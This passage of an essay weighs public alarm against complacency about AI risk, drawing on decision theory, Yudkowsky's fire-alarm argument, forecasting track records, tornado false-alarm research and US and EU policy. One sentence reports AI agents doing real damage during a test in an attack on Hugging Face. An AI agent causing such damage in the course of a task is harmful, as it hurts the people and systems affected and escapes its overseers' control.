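Restrictions on data centers would slow AI development, as some campaigners might hope, only if most of the places where companies could build adopted them. Companies need enormous amounts of computing power to train the most powerful models, but they can sometimes build elsewhere. Cato points to Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, and a company facing a 180-day moratorium in a Maine town may just move its project to another county. The election is also a discouraging test of Trippenbach and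 colleagues' hope that anger about everyday harms will carry over to catastrophic ones, because by election day anger about data centers had led mostly to proposals about data centers.

The European Union, by contrast, adopted its AI Act in 2024, when AI was not an important issue for its voters. The act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of human control under the accompanying code of practice. Officials, experts and companies settled these rules with little public pressure, and the rules are legally binding, unlike the White House accord. But in July 2026 the Union postponed other parts of the act, on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, until at least December 2027, and few politicians risked losing an election over the delay.

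## Is alarm or complacency the larger problem?

Whether people are too alarmed or too complacent about AI depends on the people and the danger. Fears that AI would disrupt the 2024 US election seem to have been exaggerated, but forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most of the public already tells pollsters it is worried, while the federal government has done little even about measures that both optimists and pessimists support.

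Alarm is fear expressed publicly and urgently, whether or not it is justified. Complacency is less worry or preparation than the evidence warrants, so it is a mistake by definition. The fair comparison is therefore between complacency and unjustified alarm. Judgments of either should rest on the evidence people had at the time, since a driver who runs a red light is reckless even if he hits nobody.

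The answer also depends on which harms one counts. Unjustified alarm can lead to bad laws, wasted money and lost freedoms. Complacency seems harmless until something goes wrong, and people may die when it does.

### How likely a danger has to be

Decision theory has a simple rule for when to raise an alarm. Let p be the probability of the harm, C the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. Raising the alarm costs C if there is no danger, or (1 − p)C on average. Staying silent costs M if there is, or pM on average. The alarm is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

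p > C / (C + M)

Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed alarm does 20. Alarm is then justified if the probability that the danger is real exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. If a false alarm does 10 units of harm instead, the threshold rises to 10/30, or about 33%.

The table applies the rule to three estimates of the risk from AI: about 3% from the forecasting tournament, a median of 10% from AI researchers and a median of 25% from safety leaders. The three groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

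| C | M | Threshold | Act at 3%? | Act at 10%? | Act at 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 20 | 20% | No | No | Yes |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | No | No | No |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two people who put the risk at 10% and 25% would make the same choice in three of the four rows. But two people who both put it at 10% could choose differently if one rated the harm of a false alarm at 1 and the other at 5. Much of the disagreement over alarm is therefore about C and M, even when people argue as if it were about p.

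C also depends on what the alarm leads to. Making developers publish their test results costs little, while halting the training of powerful models worldwide would cost a great deal. A 10% risk might justify requiring publication but not a halt.

The rule also favors alarm too much, because it assumes that a timely warning prevents all of the harm. If a warning prevents only a tenth of it, the loss from staying silent falls from 20 to 2, and the threshold rises from 5% to 33% even when a false alarm does little harm.

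People who warn about unlikely dangers will often look foolish. If each danger they warn about has a 10% chance of happening, nine in ten won't happen, on average. A few failed warnings are therefore weak evidence that people should have kept quiet. But this also makes habitual alarmists hard to refute, unless they give probabilities that others can check over many predictions.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole calculation. Their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful tool that people can keep under control. An insurer can work out the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model, so estimates of its likelihood are personal judgements and often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs are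 uncertain too, and a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Officials still have to choose, and a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk were below the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI is right. Their examples include protection for whistleblowers and early-warning systems. These measures have a small C, so they are worth taking whether the risk is 2% or 30%. But they concede that some defences against a superintelligence would make other AI risks worse, and vice versa. In those cases officials have to judge how likely each danger is.

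Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the best choice. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether there is any real risk of a catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals. But astronomers agree on what to measure for an asteroid and can expect an answer years before any impact.

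### Smoke without a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that nobody should expect a moment of agreement about the risk from AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost every kind of intellectual work about as well as people. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Only 10% of students reported it when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care.

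If three students had each had an independent 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). At least one responded in three of the eight groups. Psychologists explain this as pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, so they all see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong.

A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. Yudkowsky predicted that AI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm, only signs that somebody could always dispute.

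Yudkowsky claimed that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He gave examples of experts who had missed what was coming in their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky selected these striking cases, so they can't show how often experts who call something distant are right.

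Yudkowsky also tested some AI researchers himself. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One chose a test of common sense on which programs scored 50% to 60%, and was confident that none would reach 80% to 90%. Within a few months a program had reached 70%, which did not disprove the prediction but came much closer to doing so.

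One objection to Yudkowsky's argument comes from research on bystanders. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, describes a study of video recordings of real public conflicts in three places. At least one bystander intervened in about 90% of them, most often when many people were present. This is partly because larger groups contain more potential helpers. If ten people each have a 20% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 89% of the time. A fight is also easy to recognise, whereas smoke might be steam. The evidence about AI is more like the smoke, so the video study weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it might seem to.

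Some of Yudkowsky's readers had other objections. One pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, which suggests that officials could decide in advance what to do if an AI system passed a certain test. Another noted that there is no alarm for an alien invasion either, so the lack of an alarm is not evidence of danger. Yudkowsky didn't claim that it was. He argued against waiting for certainty, and his argument would hold even if AGI were a century away.

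Part of his forecast now seems wrong. He expected the heads of major research groups to keep publishing articles against such fears until the very end, but several signed the extinction statement in 2023. Pluralistic ignorance also describes the public poorly, because people can read in the newspaper that most others are worried. It better describes officials and researchers, who could damage their reputations by panicking too early.

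### Correct warnings that people ignored

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R.P. Eddy, who runs an intelligence firm, collected cases of this kind in their 2017 book *Warnings*. In one, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told American regulators from 2000 onwards that Bernard Madoff was running a fraud, which collapsed in 2008. In another, Ivor van Heerden warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans, as Katrina did in 2005.

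Clarke and Eddy found that officials tend to dismiss dangers that have never occurred before, sound outlandish, or are nobody's clear responsibility. Existential risk from AI fits all three descriptions. The personality of whoever gives the warning matters too, since people who are right and obsessive are often hard to work with.

A collection of correct warnings, like a collection of successful ones, leaves out the obsessive people who were wrong, who meet the same resistance and deserve it. Clarke and Eddy partly answer this by also examining warnings about dangers that had not yet happened, including the journalist Laurie Garrett's about a pandemic and Yudkowsky's about AI. COVID-19 arrived within three years, but one success is a weak test, particularly when many epidemiologists expected a pandemic anyway.

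### Experts' record as forecasters

If experts are complacent about AI, their forecasts of its progress should be too low, and several have been. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament that produced the 3% estimate. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its summary, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated AI progress, though they did much better than educated members of the public. They overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general.

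The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

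A reader's comment on that article weakens the example. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. Five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The panel's forecast was still too low, but this one result gives little indication of how far off it was.

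Other forecasters did better, though their notable errors were again underestimates. In a public survey about 2025, the median forecast for one set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* judges most of the forecasts good but finds that one, on cybersecurity, was 20 percentage points too low. A later correction widened the error on a test of computer use, where forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%.

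These results support the claim that people have been complacent about how fast AI is developing. They are weaker evidence of complacency about danger, because an expert can be surprised by how well a model programs and still be right that it isn't dangerous. Underestimating the speed matters most for preparation. If AI reaches some dangerous ability in three years instead of the expected six, a safety agency that takes four years to set up will be too late.

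Heads of AI companies may have exaggerated AI progress, even if experts have underestimated it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

The public is more worried than the experts but expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Public alarm therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that AI will soon be extremely capable.

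### What unjustified alarm can cost

Alarm can start with a misreading of the evidence. In May 2026 METR added a new model to its chart of task lengths at about 16 hours, and frightened posts spread on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called the reaction excessive. He repeated his point that the figures require only 50% success, and added that the chart covers only software tasks. He also criticised people who assumed that task lengths would keep doubling. He calls this the "trillion pound baby" fallacy, after an eight-pound baby that would weigh over a trillion pounds soon after its twelfth birthday if its weight kept doubling every four months.

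METR's staff have also said people read too much into the chart. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits in precision".

Marcus is right about the chart, but this offers limited reassurance. He acknowledges that METR's version for 80% success has the same general shape, at a lower level. If the tasks AI can do at 80% success are a tenth as long as those it can do at 50%, and the length doubles every seven months, AI reaches a given task length at 80% about two years later than at 50%. The doubling will stop at some point, but nobody knows whether it will stop before AI becomes dangerous. Marcus seems to allow for this, since he wrote that there was no need "(yet?)" to panic.

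Alarm does more serious harm when it leads to bad policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against "nonproliferation", which means using licences, export controls or bans on openly released models to limit who can have powerful AI. If a few companies controlled the technology, they would gain power over everyone else, and only their researchers would have the access that safety research needs. A flaw in one widely used model would also affect every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

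*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that because rivals can match the most advanced models within months, a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would need ever stricter controls. It might begin with licences and end by deciding what researchers could publish. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If fear of criminals had kept the restrictions in place, everyone would have been less secure.

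Alarm about nuclear power may have done more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a public backlash is widely thought to have held the technology back. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors after the Fukushima accident had led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the power. Few people attribute these deaths to alarm, so comparisons of alarm with complacency tend to omit them.

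Supporters of stronger measures can answer that governments have not done most of what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The White House accord is voluntary, and state laws mainly require disclosure. A delay of a few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early testing could help defenders in this way. They are also confident that a badly behaved system would fail in less critical work before anyone gave it power. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 casts some doubt on this view, because the agents did real damage during a test.

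People who believe AI is exceptional need not favour restrictions either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the first essay, rejects that essay's view of AI as merely a new tool but says its policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

The claim that alarm makes people give up has less support, because fear appeals do not seem to backfire even when they offer no remedy.

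### Crying wolf

Failed predictions might also make people ignore later ones. The Cato Institute notes that the World Economic Forum named AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat in 2024. The effect on that year's American election was "underwhelming", and the 2026 midterms also passed without serious disruption. Cato advises against panic. The warnings may have helped prevent disruption, since technology companies had set up teams to watch for interference, but Cato gives more credit to voters' judgement.

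The best research on false alarms concerns tornadoes. On average, 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), so a tornado follows about one warning in four. By the rule above, forecasters who issue such warnings act as if a missed tornado were at least three times as bad as a false alarm.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared tornado casualties in parts of the United States with different rates of false alarms. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the rate was one standard deviation higher. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons said there was merit in reducing false alarms, even though this can mean missing storms or giving less notice.

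*Cry Wolf Effect?*, by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states and reached a different conclusion. People's estimates of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the actual rate in their county, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The actual rate did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

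Simmons and Sutter measured deaths, which are harder to misreport than sheltering. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how many people live in mobile homes, and statistical adjustments may not account for every difference. Lim and colleagues asked people directly, and people may say they take shelter when they don't. The evidence is mixed and doesn't support the claim that false alarms are harmless or that a few of them destroy trust.

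If there is a cry-wolf effect, it increases C, the harm from a false alarm. Suppose each false alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to heed a later, true warning that would save 20. That adds 1 to C, raising it from 1 to 2, and the threshold rises from about 5% to 9%, which makes alarm a little harder to justify.

Warnings about AI also differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and people can see whether it was right. A warning that AI might cause extinction this century can't be checked that quickly, so it can't soon be proved wrong, but it can't earn trust by being proved right either. Tornado warnings also come from one government agency, while AI warnings come from many people, so a commentator's exaggerated forecast about elections or jobs could damage the reputation of a researcher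 who had nothing to do with it. People who warn about AI therefore have reason to criticise bad predictions, including those from their own side.

### An alarmed public and complacent institutions

Alarm and complacency can coexist in the same country. A majority of Americans think AI could get out of control, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose drastic measures, describe the US government's preparations as underwhelming. As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. Their preferred policy is resilience, or strengthening society's ability to withstand harm. This would mean better defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, and stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders.

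They blame a lack of capacity more than a lack of worry. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and the federal government is bad at all of these. The president alone can order restrictions on AI companies, and such an order is morally appealing because it places the burden on those who create the danger. An official can therefore be as worried as any voter and still work for a complacent institution, one that prepares less than the evidence warrants.

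People who follow AI closely may misjudge the public as well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the survey about 2025 were about right on AI test scores but overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. They may have assumed that voters were as concerned as the people around them.

Institutions that prepare too little make a later overreaction more likely. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if governments neglect resilience, they may be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), a discussion of the magazine's poll, Kobe Yank-Jacobs similarly feared that only a crisis would make voters give AI a higher priority. Laws written after a crisis can be careless. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced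 a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any information about making bombs on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.
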